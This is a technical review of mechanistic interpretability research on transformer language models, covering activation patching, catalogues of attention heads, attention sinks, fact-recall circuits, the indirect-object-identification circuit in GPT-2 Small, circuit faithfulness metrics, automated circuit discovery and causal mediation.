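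A 2026 article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits thread, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, accounts for some of these effects. Its *Jacobian lens* estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect the final layer, at the same position and at later ones. Averaging these estimates over a thousand prompts gives one matrix per layer, which approximates the effect of all the layers that follow. The lens therefore lists words that an activation tends to make the model produce across many contexts, which can differ from what the activation does in a particular prompt. It recovers meaningful words at earlier layers than the logit lens can, but its readouts from roughly the first third of the model are still mostly uninterpretable.

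### Activation patching, step by step

Activation patching captures effects that pass through later layers because the model recalculates those layers after the change. The following example uses invented numbers to show the procedure on two prompts that differ in one word.

1. Run the model on "The capital of France is" and save its activations. This is the clean run. The logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome" is +3.
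2. Run it on "The capital of Italy is", the corrupted run. The same difference is now −3.
3. Run the Italy prompt again, but replace one activation with the saved one from the France prompt. It might be the output of a feedforward block at the position of the country's name. Let the model compute everything after that point as usual.
4. Measure the difference again. Suppose it is +1.5.
5. Divide the recovered part of the gap by the whole gap: (1.5 − (−3)) / (3 − (−3)) = 4.5 / 6 = 0.75.

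The patch recovered 75 percent of the gap, which means the patched activation carries much of the information that separates the two answers. The researcher then repeats the procedure for other layers and positions. The percentages from different patches don't have to add up to 100. Patching the embedding of the country's name always recovers the whole gap, because the prompts differ nowhere else. Patching the last position after the final layer also always recovers the whole gap. Researchers want to know where the information sits between these two points.

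Copying clean activations into a corrupted run is called *denoising*, and copying corrupted activations into a clean run is called *noising*. The two methods can give different results. If a second head compensates for damage to the first, noising the first head changes little and makes it look unimportant, but denoising it may still shift the answer. If a prediction needs both heads, denoising only one has little effect, while noising either one breaks the prediction.

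Instead of taking the replacement from a matched prompt, some researchers use an average activation over many prompts, zeros, or an activation from a run with random noise in the input. Ferrando and colleagues caution that zeros and noise can push a model into states that never occur in normal use, which makes the results harder to trust. The noise version, known as *causal tracing*, has nevertheless been influential. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025) illustrates it with "The capital of Canada is". The researcher adds noise to the embedding of "Canada" until the model no longer answers "Ottawa", then restores clean activations one place at a time to see which ones bring the answer back.

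*Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies causal tracing to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many feedforward networks, called "experts". It tests whether recovery depends on one particular expert or only on the selected group. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, one expert in layer 44 contributed repeatedly across facts, but the result differed in the other model tested.

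Patching requires a separate run for every place a researcher wants to test, which takes a lot of compute in large models. *Attribution patching* uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once, with two forward passes and one backward pass. Many researchers had thought LayerNorm caused the errors in these estimates. Baroni and colleagues found that removing LayerNorm did not significantly improve the estimates, so most of the error must come from elsewhere in the network.

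### The catalogue: attention heads

The last part of the primer collects what researchers had learned with these techniques. Its longest list is of attention heads with recognizable jobs.

| Type of head | What it does |
|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attends to the token just before the current one |
| Subword-joiner | Attends to earlier pieces of the same word |
| Syntactic | Attends to a token with a particular grammatical role, such as a verb's object |
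| Duplicate-token | Attends to earlier occurrences of the current token |
| Induction | Finds what followed the current token last time and raises its score |
| Copy-suppression | Lowers the score of a word that is in the text and that the model is about to repeat |
| Successor | Raises the score of the next item in a sequence, such as "Tuesday" after "Monday" |

Gould and colleagues identified successor heads from the weights, without a prompt. They passed tokens such as "Monday" through the first feedforward block and then through a head's OV matrix, and compared the result with the model's output vectors. A successor head raised the score of the next item in the sequence, such as "Tuesday". They found such heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2.

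McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier heads push the model toward repeating "love". The copy-suppression head attends to "love" and lowers its score, and the head's OV matrix would do the same for almost every token in the vocabulary. Copy suppression also helps explain why removing a head sometimes does less damage than expected. When a copying head is removed, the suppression head has nothing to suppress and stops lowering the score.

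The labels describe only part of what most heads do. Krzyzanowski and colleagues examined the ten most prominent sparse-autoencoder features in each head of GPT-2 Small and judged that only about 10 percent of the heads perform a single task.

#### Induction heads and learning from examples

Ferrando and colleagues describe induction heads as widespread and cite evidence that these heads are important for in-context learning. They also mention *function vectors*, a mechanism that researchers had only recently found. A function vector is a compact representation of a task, such as naming a word's opposite, that certain attention heads build from the examples in a prompt. Adding this vector to the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

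Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two mechanisms in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They used a form of patching to find the heads behind function vectors. They shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so the examples no longer demonstrated the task, replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer recovered. Then they disabled each kind of head and tested the models on tasks with ten examples in the prompt.

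Disabling either induction heads or function-vector heads initially reduced accuracy. But heads that score high on one measure also tend to score fairly high on the other, so Yin and Steinhardt repeated the test without disabling the heads that ranked highest on the other measure. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads then reduced accuracy about as much as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

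This narrows the entry on induction heads without overturning the earlier work. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, which compares predictions late and early in a text, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads mattered more in models with over 345 million parameters. The two groups used "in-context learning" to mean different things. The mechanisms may also be related, because many function-vector heads began training as induction heads, and none changed in the other direction. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) adds some independent support, reporting middle-layer heads that contribute to abstract pattern tasks and interpreting their outputs as function vectors.

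#### Attention sinks

Many heads put most of their attention on a token with little meaning, such as a comma or the marker that opens the text. The primer favors the explanation that these *attention sinks* let a head do nothing. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its attention somewhere. Kobayashi and colleagues tested this by measuring the vectors that heads copy from such tokens. These vectors were small, so even a very large attention weight added almost nothing to the residual stream.

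Later experiments on architecture support this account. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, notes that sinks shrink or disappear when designers modify softmax or give heads a gate that can shut off their output. It adds that the account does not yet explain how training produces sinks.

Other researchers have proposed a more active role for attention sinks. According to *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025), sinks limit how much information mixes between tokens, which makes a model less sensitive to a change in any one token. This would explain why sinks are stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces sinks to one layer where the first token's activations become very large and nearly identical for every input, and rejects the idea that softmax causes them.

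Some of these explanations are compatible. The sum-to-one rule could make a sink useful, while the large activations determine which token becomes one. The remaining disagreement is over whether a sink's contents matter. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations that remain open. A sink may be an empty position that heads use when no other token is relevant, or a place where the model stores information for later. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* found that models performed better when the sink's representation could vary somewhat, which is hard to explain if its contents have no effect.

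### The catalogue: feedforward blocks and the residual stream

Ferrando and colleagues describe a rough progression in what feedforward neurons do across layers. Early neurons mostly detect short sequences of tokens. Neurons in the middle layers respond to more abstract properties, such as whether a number refers to a quantity of people. Late neurons raise or lower the scores of whole groups of possible next tokens.

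Gurnee and colleagues checked whether different models develop the same neurons. They compared GPT-2 models trained from different random weights, looking for pairs of neurons whose activations rose and fell together on the same text. Only 1 to 5 percent of neurons had such counterparts. This fits the weaker version of the universality hypothesis better than the stronger one, at least if neurons are the right units to compare.

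Some of the shared neurons seemed to control how confident the model was. Stolfo and colleagues later explained how these *entropy neurons* work. Their output vectors point in directions that barely affect the comparison with output tokens, so they have little direct effect on any token's score. But they make the residual stream larger, so LayerNorm divides everything by a larger number. In the invented model, doubling the divisor would turn scores of 9 and 6 into 4.5 and 3, and the probability of "Paris" would fall from 95 to 82 percent. Direct logit attribution doesn't capture this effect because it holds the divisor constant. Baroni and colleagues confirmed the account in GPT-2, where these neurons were inactive after LayerNorm was removed.

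The primer treats the residual stream as a channel through which components communicate. Its values grow roughly exponentially from layer to layer. Some components appear to clear out old information, since certain neurons add a vector that points opposite to the direction they respond to. A few dimensions hold values far larger than the rest, and deleting those dimensions damages performance.

Ferrando and colleagues say researchers know little about which features the residual stream contains at each layer, but they cite early evidence that the middle layers hold the most abstract content. When Tigges and colleagues altered the residual stream to reverse a text's sentiment, the change had the most effect in those layers. The Jacobian lens shows a similar pattern. Readable concepts appear after the early layers, and the upcoming word dominates near the end. The lens can show only concepts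 that correspond to single tokens, so it misses much of the stream's content.

### The catalogue: how a model recalls a fact

Recalling a fact takes several components working together. For "LeBron James plays the sport of", Ferrando and colleagues piece together an account from several studies:

1. Early attention heads gather the parts of the name at its last token.
2. Feedforward blocks in the early and middle layers add information about the person at that same position, including the sport.
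3. Other heads carry information about the relation, "plays the sport of", to the end of the prompt.
4. Later heads extract "basketball" from the name's position and copy it to the end.

The evidence for the second step comes largely from causal tracing by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They found that restoring activations at the subject's last token recovered the correct answer, and that feedforward blocks accounted for most of the effect. Chughtai and colleagues complicated the fourth step. Using direct logit attribution, they found that some heads promote facts about the subject regardless of the question, while others promote plausible answers to the question regardless of the subject. The correct answer wins because both kinds of head promote it. For capitals, the catalogue includes a different account, by Merullo and colleagues, in which the middle layers promote "Poland" and a later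 feedforward block converts it into "Warsaw".

Later work supports the claim that the subject's last token matters early on. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applied causal tracing to four models, two of which fill in hidden words using context from both sides instead of generating text from left to right. All four showed the same early site at the last subject token, mainly in the feedforward blocks.

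It is less clear whether feedforward blocks dominate in every model. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, found the expected pattern in GPT and Llama models, but in Qwen models the early attention layers had the larger effect. Their tests conflicted, since one way of blocking those attention layers barely reduced the effect, and the difference reappeared only with a more forceful method. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also found extra early attention effects in Qwen, but the feedforward blocks had a larger effect. Model families may therefore differ only in degree. A strong effect in early attention also does not show that attention layers store the fact, because in the primer's account those layers assemble the name.

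The evidence is weaker for the idea that a fact sits in a particular layer. Restoring a single feedforward block usually has little effect, so researchers doing causal tracing tend to restore several neighboring layers together. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows how this can mislead. In one diffusion model, restoring ten layers at a time produced two peaks, one early and one late. When the researchers restored layers individually, only the attention in the first layer had a large effect, about 0.23 on their scale, while no feedforward block exceeded roughly 0.03. They concluded that the late peak was an artifact of the method and that the early layers supplied the fact only as a group.

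Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers needed to retrieve each fact. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B on 2,000 prompts each. For a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they first froze the activations at the name after a given layer and checked whether the model still answered "German". On average, the models needed no further processing of the name after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen, which agrees with the timing in the primer.

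Next they tried skipping layers before that point by replacing their activations with those from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer remained "German", the model had not needed those layers to process Merkel's name. Nearly every fact required several layers, often with gaps between them. At least one layer was unnecessary in 33 percent of the Llama cases and 79 percent of the Qwen cases. For about four facts in five, the researchers also found a second set of layers, usually deeper in the model, that could produce the same answer.

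Hochman and colleagues call the common view that specific feedforward layers store facts "simplistic and misleading". They give strong evidence that several layers are needed, but their evidence for the backup routes is weaker because these appeared only under intervention, and the model may never use them in an ordinary run.

These results bear on attempts to edit a model's factual knowledge. Ferrando and colleagues had already reported a puzzling 2023 finding by Hase and colleagues that the layers with the strongest causal-tracing results were often not the best ones to edit. Hochman and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at any stage the name's representation has to pass through, whether or not the fact is stored there.

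## Rai and colleagues: a guide arranged by research task

A newcomer who knows how to patch an activation still has to decide which model to study, what to patch first and when to believe the result. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) arranges the field around these decisions. It divides research into the study of features, circuits and universality. For each, it provides a beginner's roadmap, a flowchart from the research question to the evaluation that names suitable techniques.

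| Question | Usual techniques | How to judge the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model represent this particular feature? | Probes | Accuracy on new examples |
| Which features does the model represent? | Logit lens, sparse autoencoders, lists of the texts that activate a neuron most | Reconstruction error, ratings of how readable the features are, effects of changing them |
| How does the model perform this task? | Ablation, activation patching, pictures of where heads attend | Faithfulness, completeness, minimality |
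| Do other models or tasks share the feature or circuit? | The same techniques, repeated across models or tasks | Degree of overlap |

Their example of a search for one feature comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who looked for 100 chosen features in seven language models. To find out whether a feedforward block represents "this text is French", they trained a probe to distinguish French texts from others using only a limited number of the block's neurons. They lowered the limit step by step, each time keeping the neurons with the largest weights. If a probe with very few neurons still works on new texts, that is evidence that those neurons represent the feature. If its positive answers are nearly always right but it misses a lot of French, the neurons may respond to something narrower, such as French nouns.

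A researcher with no particular feature in mind first gathers clues about each neuron or sparse-autoencoder latent, then looks for a label that fits them. These clues can miss features. On the prompt "English translation for nourriture is", the logit lens may show "food" but is unlikely to show that the model has recognized French, because it only reveals information that bears on the next word. The standard for accepting a label can also be lenient. In a 2022 study by Elhage and colleagues, people marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations, which is little evidence that the rule explains the weaker ones.

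To study universality, a researcher has to decide what should vary between models, such as their size, training data or random starting weights. How much the models appear to share depends heavily on the unit of comparison. Few neurons had counterparts across GPT-2 models, but two later studies found that sparse-autoencoder latents were highly similar across models of different designs and sizes. Rai and colleagues suggest that polysemantic neurons may have obscured features the GPT-2 models shared. Results for circuits are also mixed. Merullo and colleagues found the same attention heads used in two different tasks, while Zhong and colleagues found that small models with different starting weights can learn different algorithms for modular addition.

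### What the revision changed

The first version of the review, from July 2024, described seven techniques separately, covered evaluation in its own section, and showed the roadmap for features and circuits in a single diagram. The revised version groups the techniques into three main families: projection onto the vocabulary (the logit lens and related methods), intervention, and sparse autoencoders. It treats probes and visualization as supporting tools. It also moves evaluation into each workflow, gives universality its own workflow, and adds case studies that follow published experiments step by step.

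The first version also mistakenly counted people's ratings of how interpretable a feature seemed as a measure of faithfulness. In the revised version, Rai and colleagues separate the two, since a label can be easy to understand and still describe nothing in the model. They acknowledge that the usual measures of faithfulness for features, such as a probe's accuracy, are only proxies.

### Circuit discovery as a procedure

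The workflow for circuits grew the most, from localization, explanation and a final evaluation to five steps:

1. Choose a behavior and build a dataset of prompts that show it. The model should perform the task well, because poor performance suggests that there is no reliable mechanism to find.
2. Draw the model as a graph. The nodes are usually attention heads and feedforward blocks, and the edges are the connections between them. Because every component adds to the residual stream, a component can have an edge to any later one.
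3. Find the nodes and edges that matter for the task by intervening on them.
4. Work out what each part does. The researcher forms a hypothesis, for example that a head copies whatever it attends to, and tests it with further experiments.
5. Evaluate the whole circuit.

Sharkey and colleagues describe nearly the same sequence and add that researchers repeat step 4. Several hypotheses usually fail before one survives, but papers usually show only the final description. A newcomer who reads only the published circuits may therefore think the work is more mechanical than it is.

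### Indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small

Rai and colleagues illustrate the procedure with the most studied circuit in any language model. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small continues the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong answer is "John", the subject.

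They filled 15 sentence templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 examples, the model gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject 99.3 percent of the time, by 3.56 on average. The indirect object's average probability was only 49 percent, so the model didn't necessarily produce the right name that often. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 percent for the same model. The scoring may explain the gap between 99.3 and 79.7 percent, because the indirect object can have a higher logit than the subject but a lower one than some other word.

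Wang and colleagues treated each attention head at each token position as a separate node in their graph, and left the feedforward blocks, LayerNorms and embeddings alone. Their corrupted prompts used the same templates with three unrelated names, as in "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". These prompts are still grammatical but have no correct answer of the kind the task requires.

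To search the graph, Wang and colleagues invented *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes what one component sends to another without changing what it sends elsewhere. They first looked for heads that directly affected the output. For each head, they replaced its contribution to the output with the one it made on a three-name sentence, keeping the other heads at their original values. Patching three heads in the last layers substantially lowered the logit difference, and patching two others raised it. They next looked for the heads that determine where those three attend, then for the heads that supply information to that second group, and so on back toward the input.

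The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, or 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position.

| Class of head | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | The word after the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | The second "John" | Detects the repetition and passes on where the first "John" was |
| Induction | The second "John" | Does the same, using the previous-token heads' record |
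| S-inhibition (4 heads) | The last word | Turns the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover (3 heads) | The last word | Attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output |
| Negative name mover (2 heads) | The last word | Lowers the score of the name it attends to |
| Backup name mover (8 heads) | The last word | Takes over the copying if the name movers are missing |

Together these heads carry out a short algorithm: find the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains.

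Wang and colleagues tested the roles separately. If the name movers copy names, they should copy any name. The researchers checked this using each head's OV matrix, as Gould and colleagues later did for successor heads. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time for each of the three name movers, compared with less than 20 percent for an average head.

Less expectedly, the experiments showed that the induction heads mainly pass later heads the position of the first "John", whereas in the repeated sequences described earlier they raise the score of a particular next token. When Wang and colleagues patched in the outputs of the induction and duplicate-token heads from sentences with altered position information, the logit difference fell by at least 88 percent as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. When they changed the names but kept the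 positions, it fell by less than 8 percent as much. A head's label from one task is therefore an unreliable guide to what it does in another.

The case study in the practical review oversimplifies this search. Path patching from each head to the output singled out only five of the 26 heads, but Rai and colleagues write as if it had identified them all. Wang and colleagues found most of the others by working backward, and they found the eight backup heads only after disabling the name movers.

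### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed the three tests of a circuit that are now standard. To run the circuit C alone, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on three-name sentences from the same template. F(C) is the average logit difference between the two names with those outputs replaced, and F(M) is the same average for the full model M.

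*Faithfulness* asks whether the circuit performs like the model. The measure is

|F(M) − F(C)|

and a small value is good. For the 26 heads it was 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87 percent of the model's performance.

A circuit can pass this test and still omit half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, A and B, and either is enough. Route A on its own is perfectly faithful, but an explanation that mentions only A is wrong about how the model works. *Completeness* exposes the omission by removing the same parts K from both the circuit and the model. For every choice of K within C, the difference

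|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

should be small. If C contains only route A and K is all of A, nothing is left of the circuit, while the model still answers correctly through B. The difference is large, and the circuit fails.

*Minimality* asks whether every part is needed. Simply deleting a part is too crude a test, because deleting a piece of route A from a circuit with both routes would change nothing. The criterion therefore allows the researcher to remove some other parts first. For each part v, there should be some set K of other parts such that

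|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

is large. Here K would be route B, after which any necessary piece of A makes a visible difference.

The circuit did reasonably well on minimality. Every head changed the logit difference by at least 1 percent of its original value, though for some the effect was small. There are too many possible sets K to test completeness on all of them, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then whole classes of heads, then an algorithm that added heads one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random sets and the classes suggested that the circuit was complete, but the algorithm found sets with a mismatch of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

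Rai and colleagues' instructions for this step mention only random removals. A beginner who followed them on this circuit would have concluded that it was complete. Checking only faithfulness would have been even more misleading. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, better than the full circuit's 0.46, but it failed the completeness test even with random removals.

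The scores also don't account for the feedforward blocks, which stayed intact in every test. Removing any one of them except the first did little damage, but removing all of them after the first left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads' score of 87 percent also depends heavily on the feedforward blocks, whose contribution is unexplained.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict a failure. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. To test this, they inserted "Mary had a good day" after John and Mary go to the store and before John hands over a bottle of milk. The model then scored "John" above "Mary" 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 percent, so the extra sentence alone did not cause the errors. They acknowledged that someone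 could have found these examples without the circuit.

### What a faithfulness score depends on

F is an average over many prompts, so errors in opposite directions cancel. If the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 5 on one and 1 on the other, both average 3, and the circuit counts as perfectly faithful despite being wrong on both prompts. Sharkey and colleagues consider this a practical problem. They cite evidence of large variation within tasks, which implies that a circuit may describe the average prompt well and any individual prompt poorly. People choose the task, so its boundaries may not match any division inside the model. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that researchers might do better to learn the division into tasks from the model itself.

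The evidence comes from Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, who also examined how the score depends on the way researchers remove everything outside the circuit. They identified six choices. In a comparison of seven earlier studies, no two had made all six in the same way. The original study of indirect objects and ACDC, an automated method, differ on four of them:

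| Choice | Indirect-object study | ACDC |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the parts | Attention heads | Attention heads and feedforward blocks |
| What to remove when testing | Whole nodes | Individual edges |
| What to put in its place | Average activation | Activation from a corrupted prompt |
| Token positions | Specific ones | All |
| Direction | Damage a normal run | Damage a normal run |
| Which parts to change | Those outside the circuit | Those outside the circuit |

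Miller and colleagues conclude that the task a circuit must perform depends partly on the ablation. An average over three-name sentences still contains the information that a name should come next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. With zeros instead, the circuit would also have to account for ordinary grammar. Miller and colleagues also ask researchers to state more exactly what they claim about a circuit.

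Other testing choices can also make a circuit look better than it is. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads, which leaves in place every connection between the remaining heads, including those not in the description. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with individual connections, then examined two more circuits, and found that seemingly minor changes in method often led to significantly different scores. Path patching and the copying test independently support the main parts of the indirect-object circuit, but the 87 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

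Faithfulness can exceed 100 percent. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports it as a proportion, where 1 means a perfect match. One circuit in the small model Pythia-70M scored 3.48, meaning that its logit difference was about three and a half times the full model's. A circuit in Gemma, a larger model, scored 0.07. As the researchers added more components, the scores moved toward 1, slowly and with reversals. A higher score is not always better, because a score far above 1 suggests that the circuit omits components that lower the logit difference.

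### Automating the search

GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads and 12 feedforward blocks. If each can influence every later one, there are 11,298 possible connections among them, too many to examine by hand. Conmy and colleagues' ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) works backward through this graph from the output. For each connection, it replaces the value carried with the one from a corrupted prompt, and permanently removes the connection if the output barely changes.

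ACDC still has to run the model for each connection it tests. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · g

Here a is the original activation, a′ is its replacement, and g is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when a changes slightly. Syed and colleagues applied the same idea to connections and called the method *edge attribution patching*. Rai and colleagues report that it outperformed ACDC at finding circuits.

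The estimate assumes that the output changes at the same rate from a to a′. Suppose the output is ReLU(a), with a equal to 2 in the normal run and −2 in the corrupted one. Patching changes the output from 2 to 0, a difference of −2. The gradient at 2 is 1, so the estimate is −4, twice the true effect. In the other direction, the gradient at −2 is 0, so the estimate is 0 even though the output changes by 2. Some researchers average the gradient over several points between the two activations, a method called *integrated gradients*. In this example the average is one half, which gives the correct −2, but a real network has many interacting nonlinear steps.

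Sharkey and colleagues say it is unclear whether such approximations are good enough. A cautious researcher can use them to shortlist candidates and then patch those properly. Automation also stops at step 3 of the procedure. ACDC and its successors return a diagram of important connections, but researchers still have to work out what the components do.

### Backup heads and easy tasks

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, although they had expected the circuit to break. Eight other heads had taken over. Before the removal, four of these had resembled name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had favored the subject. Wang and colleagues guessed that the redundancy came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, but they did not test this.

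At step 3, backup heads make the heads they replace look dispensable. The negative name movers lower the score of the right answer, so an algorithm that selects the parts that help most will leave them out, even though the model uses them every time. Sharkey and colleagues list both problems as unsolved in circuit discovery.

Their last objection concerns which tasks researchers study at all. Wang and colleagues chose indirect objects partly because a simple algorithm solves the task. The other circuits in Rai and colleagues' catalogue involve similarly tidy problems:

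| Task | Example | Model | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing years | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", then a number above 32 | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 feedforward blocks |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys in the cabinet", then "are" | Pythia-70M | Fewer than 100 sparse-autoencoder latents |
| Multiplication | "2 * 4", then "8" | Llama 3 8B | 20 heads, all feedforward blocks |

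A researcher can score each of these tasks by checking a token or two, and success on them is little evidence of how the procedure would work on an essay or a plan. Model size alone is not the obstacle, since Lieberum and colleagues studied multiple-choice answers in Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters. But Sharkey and colleagues note that attempts to explain less carefully selected behavior have been less successful.

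The roadmap encourages this selection by advising beginners to choose tasks the model performs well. The advice is sensible for finding a mechanism but steers them away from the errors that a safety researcher might most want to explain. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* partly corrects this by returning to indirect objects because GPT-2 Small gets some of the prompts wrong.

### A common benchmark and a different kind of graph

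Two projects from 2025 respond to different parts of this criticism. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark*, by Aaron Mueller and colleagues, covers four tasks and five models, with one track for finding circuits and another for finding the variables a model computes. The circuit track tests every method on the same prompts and removes components in the same way. It also scores each method over a range of circuit sizes, so a researcher cannot pick the size that looks best. One measure rewards circuits that recover the model's performance, while another rewards circuits that match the model and so gives credit for including components that work against the answer.

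Attribution methods and methods that learn which connections to keep did best in the circuit track. This supports gradient-based estimates somewhat, at least for ranking components on these tasks. The benchmark makes scores comparable, but it does not establish that its way of removing components is right, and people still chose the tasks. In 2026, Barez and colleagues were still arguing for standardized evaluation and proposed their own five-dimension framework.

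Testing AI agents on indirect object identification, one of the benchmark's tasks, raises a further problem. The circuit is famous, so an agent that appears to rediscover it may partly be remembering it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the published circuit, including the numbers of particular heads. GPT-5 credits the work to Anthropic, although Wang and colleagues were at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley. It also describes the S-inhibition heads as suppressing the subject's logit, when they mainly affect where the name movers attend.

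Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic changed the procedure more radically in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). They explain one prompt at a time with an *attribution graph*, whose nodes are sparse, more readable units instead of heads and feedforward blocks. They build it as follows:

1. Train a substitute for the feedforward blocks, called a *cross-layer transcoder*. Each of its units reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the feedforward output at that layer and every later one.
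2. Run the original model on a prompt. Fix the attention weights and LayerNorm divisors at the values they take there, and add correction terms so that the substitute reproduces the original activations exactly.
3. Calculate how much each active unit contributes to each later unit and to the output. With the attention weights and divisors fixed, these contributions simply add up, as in direct logit attribution.
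4. Remove the weak connections, group related units, and test the resulting explanation by intervening on the original model.

This avoids averaging over a task, because there is only one prompt. It also avoids first-order error within the *replacement model*, the version of the model that contains the substitute, because contributions there are linear once the other quantities are fixed. But the replacement model may not compute things the way the original does. Without the correction terms, the largest replacement for an 18-layer test model predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the prompts. In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the researchers reported satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This success rate is modest, but it is a better guide to how widely the method works than a few selected successes would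 be.

Attribution graphs miss backup components, because a component that becomes active only after other components are damaged does not appear in a graph of an undamaged run. The graphs also take the attention weights as given, so for "When Mary and John went to the store", a graph could show that information about "Mary" reached the output, but not why the name movers attended to "Mary" instead of "John". Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads explain that step.

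## Mueller and colleagues: a survey arranged by causal mediators

The indirect-object circuit and an attribution graph are hard to compare as explanations because the first consists of attention heads and the second of sparse learned units. In *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of *mediator*, their term for the unit a researcher intervenes on, largely determines what a study can find. They group studies first by mediator and then by how the researcher searches for the units that matter. Other reviews group studies by technique, even when two techniques examine the same components and share the same weaknesses.

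The term "mediator" comes from causal mediation analysis, a framework for measuring how a cause produces its effect through intermediate steps. In a language model, the cause is the prompt, the effect is the output, and anything the network computes in between can be a mediator. Vig and colleagues popularized this approach in 2020, when they measured how much individual neurons and attention heads contributed to gender bias.

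### Total, direct and indirect effects

Take a network with an input x, one hidden unit z and an output y:

z = 2x

y = 3z + x

The input reaches the output by two paths, one through z and one that bypasses it. When x is 0, both z and y are 0. Changing x to 1 has three effects that a researcher can measure separately:

| Effect | What changes | New output | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | x becomes 1, and z follows to 2 | 3·2 + 1 | 7 |
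| Indirect, through z | x stays at 0, but z takes the value 2 | 3·2 + 0 | 6 |
| Direct | x becomes 1, but z stays at 0 | 3·0 + 1 | 1 |

Activation patching measures the indirect effect. Mueller and colleagues' formula for this effect subtracts the patched result from the unpatched one, which would give −6 here. Their diagram subtracts in the opposite order, as the table does.

The direct and indirect effects add up to the total only because this network is linear. Suppose the output were instead the larger of z and 2x. Changing x from 0 to 1 would then have a total effect of 2. Setting z alone to 2 would also raise the output by 2, and so would changing x while holding z at 0, so the indirect and direct effects would add up to 4. Starting from x = 1 and setting z back to 0 would change nothing, because the direct path would keep the output at 2. Backup heads create the same problem in real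 models. The total effect still always equals the direct effect plus the indirect effect measured in the opposite direction, here 2 + 0.

The replacement value also affects which units a researcher finds. To study why a model continues "The key" with "is", a researcher can swap in activations from "The keys". This finds only units that respond to whether the noun is singular or plural. Setting units to zero finds more units, including irrelevant ones. For example, removing a neuron that detects the word "dog" might make "is" less likely after "The dog", although that neuron has no general role in grammar.

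### What each kind of unit reveals and hides

Mueller and colleagues use "neuron" for any single number in a layer's output, a broader definition than Ferrando and colleagues use. By that definition, GPT-2 Small has 768 neurons in each of its 12 layers. The last column of the table shows how much computation each method would need for that model and one pair of prompts, based on the survey's estimates.

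| Mediator | What it makes easy | What it hides | Runs to test every one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full layer | Rough localization, some editing | How the layer stores a concept, and how to change it without changing others | 12 |
| Attention head | Tracking information that moves between tokens | The several jobs that one head may do | 144 |
| Neuron | Fine-grained tests without any extra training | Concepts spread over many neurons | 9,216 |
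| Set of neurons | Concepts that several neurons share | Concepts that do not line up with neurons | About 10²⁷⁷⁴ |
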